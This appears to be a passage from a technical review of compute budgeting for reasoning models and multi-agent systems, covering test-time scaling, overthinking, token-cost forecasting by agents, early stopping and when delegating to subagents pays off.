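Recent results on competitive programming favour sequential compute when the budget is in tokens. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a single attempt used about 60,000 tokens and succeeded about 34% of the time. With 160,000 tokens, repeated checking and refining succeeded about 49% of the time, compared with 45% for parallel attempts. Combining the two did best at larger budgets. When the budget is in minutes, parallel attempts can be the better choice. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), they reached the same maths accuracy up to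 1.6 times faster but used more tokens.

### Spending according to difficulty

The best use of compute depends on difficulty, so an agent that knew how hard each question was could use much less. Snell and colleagues sorted questions into five difficulty levels and chose the best mix of revisions and fresh attempts for each. This approach did better with 64 answers per question than parallel sampling did with 256. On the hardest level, extra compute helped little, however it was used. But they measured difficulty from 2,048 attempts at each question and left those attempts out of the compute total, so the fourfold saving assumes the agent already knows how hard each question is.

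Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, replaced most of that measurement with a prediction. They put a price λ on compute and give each question the number of samples *b* that maximises

accuracy(*b*) − λ × cost(*b*)

λ is the shadow price of compute. Raising it never increases total compute use, so a simple search finds the value that fits the budget. Easy and hopeless questions each get one sample because a second adds nothing. The rest of the budget goes to questions where more samples still improve accuracy.

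This needs the accuracy curve of every question, so Zhai and colleagues worked it out on training questions and trained a small classifier to predict *b* from features that take little compute to obtain, such as a question's length and the model's uncertainty on a quick first pass. With a limit of three samples per question on average, DeepSeek-V3 reached 57.5% on competition maths, compared with 53.4% with samples assigned at random and 58.6% with perfect knowledge of the curves. Their headline gain of 12.8% is less impressive because it comes from another model and a baseline that gives every question two samples. A majority vote between two answers can't improve on the first.

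The method in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (Zuo and Zhu, 2025) needs no training questions because it learns while it runs. It treats the task as a bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find out which slot machines pay while playing them. In each round, the method gives every remaining question one more attempt, and it drops a question once an answer scores above a threshold. If 100 questions have success chances of 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, stopping each one at its first success takes about 519 attempts in total on average. An equal split takes roughly 10,000, because every question has to get as many attempts as the hardest one needs.

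Zuo and Zhu tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, with an average of 16 attempts per question. Coverage was 10.7 points higher than with an equal split, but accuracy was only 2.5 points higher because a scoring model had to recognise the right answers. The basic rule also did badly on problems that 16 attempts had failed to solve, because it kept trying impossible ones. Favouring problems on which the model's answers varied worked better, because the model's answers to impossible problems were often incomplete or malformed and varied less.

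No fixed rule seems to work well in every case. In each of its main tests, Iyengar's planner came within 0.8 points of the best possible allocation, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one. But the planner estimates success rates and checking errors from a trial with known answers, which a parent agent doesn't have for a one-off research subtask.

### Plan-and-Budget

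Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Plan and Budget*, apply the same reasoning within one question. They treat an answer as a sequence of sub-questions and model the uncertainty left in sub-question *j* after *b*ⱼ tokens as

*U*ⱼ(*b*ⱼ) = *c*ⱼ / *b*ⱼ^βⱼ + a constant

*c*ⱼ is the uncertainty that thinking can remove, βⱼ sets how fast it falls, and the constant is ambiguity that no amount of thinking resolves. The best division of a budget *B* makes the last token on each sub-question remove the same amount of uncertainty. If β is the same for all of them, this gives

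*b*ⱼ = *B* × *c*ⱼ^(1/(β+1)) / Σ *c*ₖ^(1/(β+1))

With β = 1, a sub-question with four times the uncertainty gets twice the tokens. Lin and colleagues use a similar formula when the βs differ, but it is only approximate in that case because the shadow price no longer cancels out.

Nobody can observe *c* and β for a new question, so the working method replaces them with guesses. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, splits the question into ordered sub-questions and scores the difficulty of each. The score gives a weight *w*ⱼ, a schedule gives a second weight ρⱼ for position, and

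*b*ⱼ = *B* × *w*ⱼρⱼ / Σ *w*ₖρₖ

Most of the schedules give more tokens to early sub-questions, on the theory that a model is least certain while it is still working out its approach. The steepest schedule weights each sub-question by the square of the number remaining, including itself. With 1,000 tokens and five equally hard sub-questions, it allots about 455, 291, 164, 73 and 18. The main model then receives the sub-questions and their limits in its prompt. It is asked to stay within these limits, but only a cutoff at 8,192 tokens is enforced.

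To score results, Lin and colleagues use *E*³ = *A*²/*T*, where *A* is accuracy in per cent and *T* the average number of tokens. Squaring the accuracy means that doubling it justifies four times the tokens. They tested four models on maths, instruction following and TravelPlanner, which asks for an itinerary that meets a set of constraints. The largest gain came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on TravelPlanner:

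| Method | Itineraries that met the constraints | Tokens | *E*³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan, no limit | 14.3% | 1,430 | 0.14 |
| No plan, one overall limit | 13.8% | 1,159 | 0.16 |
| Plan, one overall limit | 22.6% | 1,241 | 0.41 |
| Plan, limits by difficulty | 23.3% | 1,222 | 0.45 |
| Plan, limits by difficulty and position | 23.1% | 1,149 | 0.47 |

Lin and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 70%, which is the relative increase from 13.8% to 23.3%. Nearly all of that increase comes from the plan. Dividing the budget among the sub-questions added less than one percentage point, less than the variation between runs.

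The division did save tokens. QwQ-32B, another of the models, used 22% fewer tokens on TravelPlanner than it did under a plan with one overall limit, and its success rate stayed at about 35%. On MATH-500, a 70-billion-parameter model's score rose from 90.4% to 93.0% while its token use fell from 2,287 to 1,469. The planning call took 15 seconds, but the shorter reasoning saved more time than that.

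*E*³ can also improve when a model uses fewer tokens but gives worse answers, which is a poor trade when the budget is already fixed. On instruction following, o4-mini used 24% fewer tokens, so its *E*³ rose from 4.84 to 5.57 even though its score dropped from 47.2 to 44.1.

### Budgets too small to buy anything

A child often needs a minimum number of tokens before it produces anything usable, whereas in Lin and colleagues' model every extra token helps a little. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports results for 1,319 school maths questions with a limit of 512 tokens for both the reasoning and the answer. When the reasoning finished in time, 99.0% of answers were right, compared with 31.8% when it didn't. Under a limit of 128 tokens, almost none of the interrupted replies contained an answer. Questions whose reasoning finishes early are also easier, so the limit explains only part of the gap.

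Interrupted reasoning can be worse than none. In *Broken Chains* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 53% at half its usual budget when it answered without reasoning, and 17% when it reasoned and ran out of budget. Models differ widely, though, and Grok still scored 80 to 90% with 30% of its budget. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares six models under limits of 1,000 tokens and up, and finds that those with shorter reasoning tend to lose less accuracy as the limit tightens.

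A model trained for long reasoning may therefore be the wrong choice for a small budget. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), a limit of 1,024 tokens cut Phi-4-reasoning's score from 72% to 53%. The ordinary Phi-4, which doesn't write long reasoning, scored 79% with an average of 379 tokens. Because of the flat stretch, halving a child's budget can lose its entire result, so it is risky for a parent to split a small budget evenly.

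### When more reasoning stops helping

As the budget grows, accuracy levels off, sometimes very early. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) defines a sufficient budget as one that keeps at least 95% of the accuracy a model reaches without a limit. On school maths and MATH-500, 256 tokens of thinking, the smallest budget tested, were sufficient. On AIME, no budget was sufficient, because some runs never settled on an answer however long they continued. *The Coupling Tax* reports a collapse at 512 tokens even though 256 were enough here, probably because its limit covers both thinking and the answer, while a limit on thinking alone leaves the model room to write its answer. A parent can also protect that room by reserving part of the child's budget for its report.

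Past the plateau, accuracy can fall, which researchers call overthinking. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this by cutting each chain of reasoning at many points and asking the model for 16 answers from each. Across six open models, average accuracy was 36% with no thinking and 72% with the full chain. But 64% of the thinking came after the point of highest accuracy, and accuracy ended 9 points below that peak. The true drop is probably smaller, because noise tends to inflate the highest of many measurements. With only four answers per point, which makes the measurements noisier, the apparent drop was 11 points.

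The loss also depends on the kind of question. On MATH-500, 79% of the thinking came after the peak but lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, so it was mostly wasted. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 17 points. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon et al., 2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, which leaves a right answer alone, from harmful overthinking, which replaces it with a wrong one. In the paper's tests of models that reason about images, methods that stop the reasoning early cut verbose overthinking by up to half but didn't reduce the harmful kind. Stopping at the first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average, but that requires already knowing the answer.

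Longer thinking can also make a small judge model less accurate. In *SLMJury* (2026), raising the token limit from 10 to 8,192 lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy at marking maths answers from 96.0% to 85.5%, because the judge followed the flawed reasoning it was supposed to check. But on questions about what a pronoun refers to, the higher limit raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%.

A token cap set in advance can save only some of the tokens wasted on overthinking. Guan and colleagues calculated that the best cap for each question would match the accuracy of full thinking with 35% of the tokens. Stopping each run at its own best point would need only 14%, because two runs on the same question often peak at different points. Both figures assume perfect hindsight, and the published methods the researchers tested fell short of them.

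## How well agents forecast what a subtask will cost

A parent agent can divide a budget only as well as it can forecast what its children will need. If the root had forecast that London would take 20,000 tokens and that Singapore would involve a 125,000-token paper, it wouldn't have given both cities the same amount. A full forecast would be a performance profile for each subtask. Researchers have mostly tested simpler forecasts of how many tokens an agent will use before it stops.

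### How much the cost varies

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models from 2025 on the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. Each model tried every bug four times. The bug that used the most tokens took, on average, about 7 million more than the bug that used the fewest.

Token use also varied when the same model worked on the same bug again. According to the paper's abstract, runs on one task can differ by up to 30 times. On average, the longest of a model's four runs on a bug used about twice as many tokens as the shortest. That twofold gap limits the accuracy of any forecast, because even someone who knew a bug's average token use exactly couldn't know how many tokens the next run would use.

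*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), another study of coding agents, found a smaller typical spread between runs of one task at one setting, a factor of 1.34. The spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost, so a forecast range should be a multiple of the central figure, such as half to twice, rather than a fixed number of tokens above and below it. Rewording the task had no measurable effect on the spread, so a parent probably can't make a child's cost more predictable by writing clearer instructions.

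How hard a task looks to people only weakly predicts how many tokens an agent will use on it. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long a developer would need for each fix. Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.32 between these estimates and token use, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Of the bugs rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour, while 11.1% of those rated at over an hour took fewer than the average bug rated at under 15 minutes.

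Token use depends heavily on the model. On average, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per bug than GPT-5. The models ranked in roughly the same order by token use on the 230 bugs that all of them solved and on the 100 that none solved. A parent that switches its children to another model therefore can't rely on the old model's records.

Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a bug by cost. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off, partly because the most expensive runs kept reopening and re-editing the same files. So if a child has gone far past its forecast, the overrun alone is no reason to expect a better answer.

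### Asking the model for a forecast

The obvious way to forecast a subtask's token use is to ask the model that will do the work. Bai and colleagues gave each agent one worked example, let it inspect the code and run the existing tests, and had it estimate its own token use without fixing anything. The best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. Input tokens, which account for most of the cost, were harder to forecast than output tokens for nearly every model.

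A correlation of 0.39 means the forecasts help only a little. When a forecast is one standard deviation above the average forecast, actual use averages only 0.39 standard deviations above its own mean. Even after the best straight-line correction, the typical error would be only about 8% smaller than if the parent had predicted the average use for every bug.

All eight models also forecast too low. The gap was largest for input tokens, where forecasts stayed within a narrow range while actual use reached the millions. A likely reason is that total input depends on rereading earlier context, which grows with the square of the number of turns, so a model that adds up the files it expects to open will miss most of the total.

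This low bias is more serious for a tree of agents than for one agent. Suppose a parent forecasts the compute needed for ten equally large subtasks, and each forecast is typically off by 50% in a random direction. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel, and the total is typically off by only 16%. But if every forecast is 30% too low, the total is also 30% too low, however many subtasks there are.

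The worked example in the prompt helped. Without it, most models didn't reliably follow the instruction to estimate without solving the task. The two that did, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, had correlations of 0.12 to 0.21, and their forecasts were even further below actual use.

Forecasting also uses tokens, because the agent has to explore the task before it can make an estimate. GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many tokens to forecast as to do the task, and Sonnet 4.5 used 32% as many. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens to forecast as to do the task. Newer Sonnet versions made better forecasts than older ones, so current models may do better than these.

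### Forecasts that change during the run

An agent learns about a task by working on it, so its later forecasts could be better than its first. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAGEN*. (They are a different team from the one behind *Plan and Budget*.) They let an agent finish a task with no warning about its budget and logged every turn. Then they replayed the log to the same model one turn at a time, asking at each point how many more tokens the run would need. The model had to give a range or declare the task impossible within the budget. Replaying the log kept the tokens used for forecasting separate from those used for the task.

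For runs that succeeded, they scored each range from *L* to *H* against the true remaining cost *R*:

score = 1 − (*H* − *L*)/*R* if *R* lies between *L* and *H*, and 0 otherwise

The score can't fall below zero. If the run needs another 1,000 tokens, a range of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6. A range of 700 to 900 scores zero because it excludes the true value. A range of 400 to 1,400 includes it but also scores zero, because the range is 1,000 tokens wide, as large as the true value itself. Declaring a successful run impossible also scores zero.

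Researchers tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, in four settings: SWE-bench, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the Search-R1 set of search questions, and a simulated warehouse business with limits on money, time and storage. On SWE-bench, the models' forecast ranges contained the true cost between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time. The researchers asked for the tightest range that would still cover the true cost and set no confidence level, so some of those misses reflect deliberately narrow ranges. The direction of the misses is more informative, since forecasts were too low more often than too high in all 20 combinations of model and setting.

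Skill at a task was a poor guide to skill at forecasting how much compute it would use. Opus 4.7 solved 71.9% of its SWE-bench tasks and GPT-5.2 Instant only 57.8%, but GPT-5.2 Instant's forecast ranges were right 44.3% of the time, compared with 30.3% for Opus 4.7. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between success and forecasting, though they apply that figure to the ranges in one place and to judgements of whether a task is possible in another. A parent agent shouldn't assume that its most capable model is its best forecaster.

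The models were also slow to recognize failing runs. After 60% of the budget was gone, they still rated more than 70% of the failing runs as feasible. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) describes similar overconfidence before a task begins. Many of the models it tested didn't correct themselves after seeing their own failures, although Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 did.

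### What early stopping saves

Predictions of failure can save compute even when they come late. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run the first time the model labeled it impossible would save 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. The savings can be this large because the model can flag a run on any turn. If it had an independent 10% chance of flagging a failing run on each turn, about two thirds of failing runs would be stopped within ten turns.

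The totals hide large differences between the settings:

| Setting | Tokens saved on failed runs | Forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 4–15% |
| SWE-bench | 7–51% | 0% |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 0–1.5% |
| Search-R1 | 0–19% | 0–1.2% |

The warehouse results raise the overall figure, and Lin and colleagues set the targets there so that half the runs would miss them. SWE-bench is closer to the work a parent agent would delegate. Sonnet 4.6 failed 20 of its 64 runs there, and early stopping would have saved 45% of the tokens in those 20. If failed runs used as many tokens as successful ones, that is about 14% of its total tokens. This estimate also excludes the tokens used to request a forecast on every turn.

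Training can improve an agent's warnings that a run will fail more easily than its predicted ranges for compute use. A small Qwen model's accuracy at telling possible Sokoban runs from impossible ones rose from 25.5% to about 90%, but its ranges still missed more than half the time. Such forecasters kept only 17 to 36% of their score when tested on a setting other than the one they had trained on. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training on the final outcomes of runs turned a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal of success or failure, so training may be able to fix late warnings.

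### Forecasting from logged runs

In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) forecast token use with small decision-tree models instead of a language model. They logged 11,712 runs by six models on 240 tasks and trained the predictors on those logs. Forecasting after every call took about 33 milliseconds per run in total and used no language-model tokens.

The method splits a run into segments, each a series of consecutive model calls, and describes a segment by three numbers: *n*, the number of calls; *g*, the growth in the context; and *b*, the tokens used beyond rereading the starting context. A segment that starts with a context of *L* tokens costs *nL* + *b*. If segment B follows segment A, the two together have

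*n* = *n*_A + *n*_B

*g* = *g*_A + *g*_B

*b* = *b*_A + *b*_B + *n*_B × *g*_A

The last term is the number of tokens reread during B because A added them to the context. If A's five calls add a total of 8,000 tokens and B then makes ten calls, the term is 80,000 tokens. A parent that forecasts each stage separately and adds up the results leaves this term out.

In one logged run, a Qwen model answered a question about a very long document. Before the run started, TokenCast forecast that it would use 526,000 tokens. The first call read 129,714 tokens and produced the answer but failed to save it because the file already existed, and the forecast rose to 835,000. The run ended after six calls and 787,465 tokens. Nearly all of those tokens came from reading the same document six times, so a trivial file error greatly increased the total.

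Across 96 comparisons, TokenCast's error was on average 14.5% lower than that of the best alternative, though it was higher in 24 of them. The gain came almost entirely after the run was under way. Before the start, its error was on average 2.2% higher than the best alternative's, and after each completed call it was 27.8% lower. The average errors for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified show the same pattern:

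| Forecast | Error before the start | Error after each call |
|---|---|---|
| Median of earlier runs | 179,000 tokens | 130,000 |
| The model's own forecast | 152,000 | 126,000 |
| TokenCast | 144,000 | 80,000 |

Runs used about 476,000 tokens on average, with about 286,000 of those still to be used when forecasts were made partway through. Before a run began, the most elaborate method's error was only a fifth lower than that of the median of earlier runs, which takes almost no compute to look up. Once some calls had finished, the model's own forecasts were hardly better than the median, and only TokenCast made good use of the new evidence.

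The models' stated ranges were too narrow. The ranges GPT-5.4 gave before the task began should have contained the actual value 90% of the time, but did so 52.7% of the time. TokenCast's ranges contained it 82% of the time, but were about twice as wide.

Forecasts based on logs from other kinds of work can be inaccurate. When Ouyang and colleagues applied TokenCast to a field missing from its training logs, its error after each call was 47% higher than the error in the model's own forecasts. After they added ten tasks from the new field, TokenCast's error was 9% lower than the model's, and with twenty tasks it was 15% lower.

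They also tested whether the forecasts could save tokens under a budget by replaying 288 logged runs with seven different caps. A controller stopped a run as soon as the tokens used so far plus the forecast for the rest exceeded the cap. Just as many runs finished as with the cap alone, and they used 21.3% fewer tokens on average across all runs. The saving was 34.6% under the tightest cap, which only 30% of runs could meet, and 7.8% under the loosest.

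This test counted a run as complete if it reached its logged end, whether or not it had fixed the bug, and GPT-5.4 fixed only about four in ten. The replay therefore shows that the controller can spot runs that will exceed a cap, but not that it leads to more solved tasks. Under every cap, total token use was higher with the model's own forecasts than with none, because the forecasts alone took an average of 166,000 tokens per run. If the parent asks for a forecast on every turn, the forecasts could easily use up the tokens saved by early stopping of the kind Lin and colleagues propose.

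### A procedure for forecasting a subtask

These results support basing the estimate on logged runs, using the model's own forecast only to adjust it, giving a range, and recalculating after the first few turns. Suppose the Singapore agent is about to start the child that will research the 1975 permits. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

The agent has a log of 20 earlier archive searches by the same model, with the forecast and actual token use for each. Median use was 110,000 tokens. The model forecasts 50,000 for the permits, but actual use in the log was typically 1.7 times the forecast, so the agent corrects this to 85,000. Because such forecasts are only weakly related to actual use, the agent moves only 40% of the way from the log's median towards the corrected figure, which gives 100,000. The 40% comes from the best correlation that Bai and colleagues found, and an agent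 with a longer log could calculate its own.

The agent bases the range on how far off earlier forecasts made this way have been. In eight of ten earlier searches, actual use was between 0.5 and 1.8 times the forecast, so the range is 50,000 to 180,000 tokens. If the child can start children of its own, the range should come from earlier subtasks that could also do so. None of the three main studies measured that case, and Ouyang and colleagues switched subagents off in one of their two setups. An agent with no relevant log can ask the model for a range, but it should raise the central figure and widen the range considerably.

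The agent also notes what the forecast assumes, so that it can update it later. Here it assumes ten turns, a starting context of 5,500 tokens and 1,000 new tokens per turn. Leaving out the small cost of output, the total is

10 × 5,500 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 100,000

After three turns, the child has read 19,500 tokens, exactly as forecast. But its third turn opened a long document that added 13,000 tokens to the context instead of 1,000, so the fourth turn will start with 20,500. If seven turns remain and each adds 1,000 tokens as before, they will cost

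7 × 20,500 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 6) = 164,500

The new forecast for the whole subtask is 184,000 tokens, slightly above the top of the range. Scaling up the average token use of the first three turns would have given only 65,000, because the child hasn't yet reread the document, and would have made the child appear well under its forecast. The update is simple arithmetic on the log, so the agent can repeat it every turn. Checking whether the child can still finish takes more compute, so the agent can do that only when the forecast jumps.

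## When to delegate and when to keep the work in one agent

Once a parent has a forecast for a subtask, its first allocation decision is whether to start a child. If it keeps the work, one agent has the whole budget. If it delegates, it spends part of the budget on another context, a task message and a report, but may get a better or faster answer.

### Comparing at the same total budget

A fair comparison between delegation and a single agent gives the single agent as many tokens as the whole group used, including those the parent used for planning and synthesis. If a parent and three children use 400,000 tokens to answer a question that a single agent failed to answer with 100,000, the extra tokens alone may explain their success. When three children each have an independent 50% chance of finding the answer, at least one will find it 87.5% of the time, but so will a single agent that makes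 three such attempts. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) makes the same comparison in theory, with one budget that can either strengthen a single agent or run many in parallel.

It is less obvious which tokens to count. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) matched output tokens. In its pilot, a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so matching all tokens would mostly have counted duplicated prompts against the group's budget. But anyone with a dollar budget pays for duplicated prompts too, so an experiment that matches only output tokens favors groups.

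### What a child can add

A child agent starts with a fresh context, which the parent can't get from a larger token budget. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a support agent that looks up a customer's order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens to the context the agent uses to reason about the fault. A child could read the history and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. Anthropic recommends delegating lookups that produce more than 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main task.

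Children can also search in parallel and cover more ground than one context holds. Anthropic describes the main benefit as thoroughness rather than speed, because groups do so much more computation that they often take longer overall than a single agent. A child can also check finished work, since it needs only the work and the criteria, not the parent's history. Such checkers tend to run one or two tests and declare success, so Anthropic advises telling them to run the full test suite. A checker that runs on the same model as its parent can still share the parent's blind spots, even with a fresh context.

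The best-known evidence for delegation is Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 planned the research and started Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, which searched in parallel and reported back. This system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research tests. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found the answers by dividing up the companies, while the single agent failed using slow, sequential searches.

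Anthropic didn't give the two systems equal budgets. It reports that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many, so a typical group uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from the larger budget. Even with the same number of tokens, a single agent might not have matched the group, because it may not be able to use the extra tokens well when working through hundreds of board members in one context.

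The lead agent was poor at judging how much effort a question deserved, so Anthropic wrote rules into its prompt:

| Query | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 subagents | 10–15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 subagents | Divided by responsibility |

Under these rules, a comparison gets 20 to 60 tool calls and a simple factual question gets at most ten. The congestion-charge question would get three subagents, and a question about London alone would get none.

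Anthropic's later guidance is more cautious. In its testing, groups of agents typically used three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because they duplicate context, exchange messages and summarise results for one another. If a group uses three times as many, it can do only as much with 600,000 tokens as a single agent can with 200,000. Anthropic also describes teams that spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then found that a better prompt for one agent worked equally well.

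### Equal thinking budgets

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single agent with five kinds of multi-agent system, all under the same limit on thinking tokens. It tests Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two sets of multi-hop questions, which require chaining several facts together.

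The sequential group split the question into ordered steps and passed each result to the next agent. The subtask group worked on independent parts in parallel. The role group included two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic. In the debate group, two agents answered and criticised each other, and in the ensemble, several agents answered independently and a judge chose. Average accuracy over the four models and two question sets was:

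| Thinking limit | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The groups' lead at 100 tokens is partly an artefact, because Gemini can exceed the limit. By Gemini's own count, the sequential group on Gemini 2.5 Pro used about 300 thinking tokens, compared with 84 for the single agent. At 10,000 tokens, three of the groups nearly caught up with the single agent, but they used much more of the allowance. On one question set, Qwen3 scored 26.3% both as a single agent and as an ensemble, but the single agent averaged 1,307 thinking tokens and the ensemble averaged 5,571.

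Tran and Kiela conclude that a single agent was the best system, or statistically tied for best, at every token limit except the lowest. Their results contain at least one exception, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.4% on the harder question set with debate at 1,000 tokens and 41.3% as a single agent.

They explain the general pattern with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context and *M* the messages that agents write from it. Then

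*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can lose information about the answer but can't add any, so an ideal reader of the full context does at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. The theorem doesn't mention token limits, and real models aren't ideal readers. It also covers a research task only if the single agent could have read everything that the children read.

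To test what happens when a model uses its context badly, Tran and Kiela corrupted Qwen3's reasoning before it answered. When they replaced 30% of the tokens at random, the single agent scored 24.3% and the sequential group scored 21.7%. When they replaced 70%, the group scored higher, with 22.5% against the single agent's 20.0%. The single agent stayed ahead when they added 30 irrelevant sentences, which is closer to the clutter in a real agent's context.

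On Gemini 2.5 Flash with 1,000 thinking tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the sequential group on 72. The group considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which helped when the single agent had looked too narrowly. But the group also drifted from the question, and on 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the group had written down the right answer but did not submit it.

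All these tasks were text questions without tools, so the study doesn't cover web research, coding, or any task where agents gather more material than one context can hold.

### Parallel and sequential tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with groups of agents on tasks that need tools. They ran up to nine models on six benchmarks, in 260 configurations. They kept prompts and tools the same and matched reasoning tokens at an average of 4,800 per trial. Of their four group designs, the centralised one, in which an orchestrator directs the other agents, is closest to a parent agent with child agents. The others were independent agents whose outputs the system simply joined, agents that debated, and a hybrid of orchestration and debate.

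| Benchmark | Single agent | Parent with children | Best group design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% |

In finance, the score rose from 34.9% with a single agent to 63.1% with a group of agents, a relative improvement of 80.8%. In Minecraft planning, every group design did 39 to 70% worse than the single agent. Averaged over all benchmarks and designs, groups and single agents performed almost the same.

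Kim and colleagues attribute the difference in results to how the tasks are structured. In finance, one agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third assessed operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent took three turns to look up a recipe, move the materials and craft a wall. When a group of agents did the same task, one handled the recipe and another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third did necessary work.

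With reasoning tokens matched at 4,800, coordination left the parent and its children fewer tokens per turn. The single agent averaged 7.2 turns, or about 670 reasoning tokens per turn, while the group averaged 27.7 turns, or about 170 tokens per turn. The match didn't cover everything the agents read. The group had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens as the single agent at nearly the same overall success rate, so it used about three times as many tokens in total.

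The study also proposes a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the rule correctly predicted whether the best group of agents would beat the single agent, though each combination had only 20 tasks. The statistical effect behind the threshold is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for the 260 configurations coming from only six benchmarks. The rule also doesn't account for differences in task structure. A single agent solved about 35% of both the finance and the command-line tasks, yet switching to a parent agent with children raised the finance score by 28 points and lowered the command-line score by 7.

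Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service tasks, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records under a written policy. Their group of an orchestrator, a database agent and a policy adviser shared one enforced budget of output tokens. The budget was larger than any single-agent run had needed in calibration. The group did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid combinations of model and task area, and tied in the other. In the two combinations where the rule clearly predicted a gain, the group did worse by 13 and 22 points. Without a budget limit, the group at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

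Part of that loss came from a design fault. The orchestrator never saw the definitions of the database agent's tools, and the database agent carried out only a quarter of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. A fix raised that share to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't rerun the experiment with it. Their result is therefore weak evidence against groups of agents in general, but it shows how much a split can hurt performance when the agent that plans lacks information another agent has.

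### Cutting a task at a bridge

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines more exactly which tasks can be split cleanly between agents. It treats an agent's run as a graph whose nodes are steps. An arrow runs from an earlier step to a later one if deleting the earlier step from the agent's history would make the later action significantly worse. An arrow is a bridge if removing it splits the graph into two unconnected parts, so only one result has to pass between them. Removing all the bridges leaves the pieces that separate agents could handle.

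Their main lemma concerns context cost, the total amount of earlier material that the agents reread. If a single bridge divides a run *S* into parts *L* and *R*, then

*C*(*L*) + *C*(*R*) ≤ *C*(*S*)

In a single context, the agent rereads all earlier work from *L* at each step in *R*. After the cut, the agent running *R* reads only one result from *L*, the one passed across the bridge. A single agent would have reread that result anyway, so the cut can't increase the total.

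Suppose a run has ten steps that each add 1,000 tokens. A single agent rereads 0 + 1 + … + 9 thousand tokens, or 45,000. If the run is split in half and only a 1,000-token result passes from the first five steps to the last five, each half rereads 10,000 tokens of its own work. The second half also rereads the result at each of its five steps, which adds 5,000 tokens and brings the total to 25,000.

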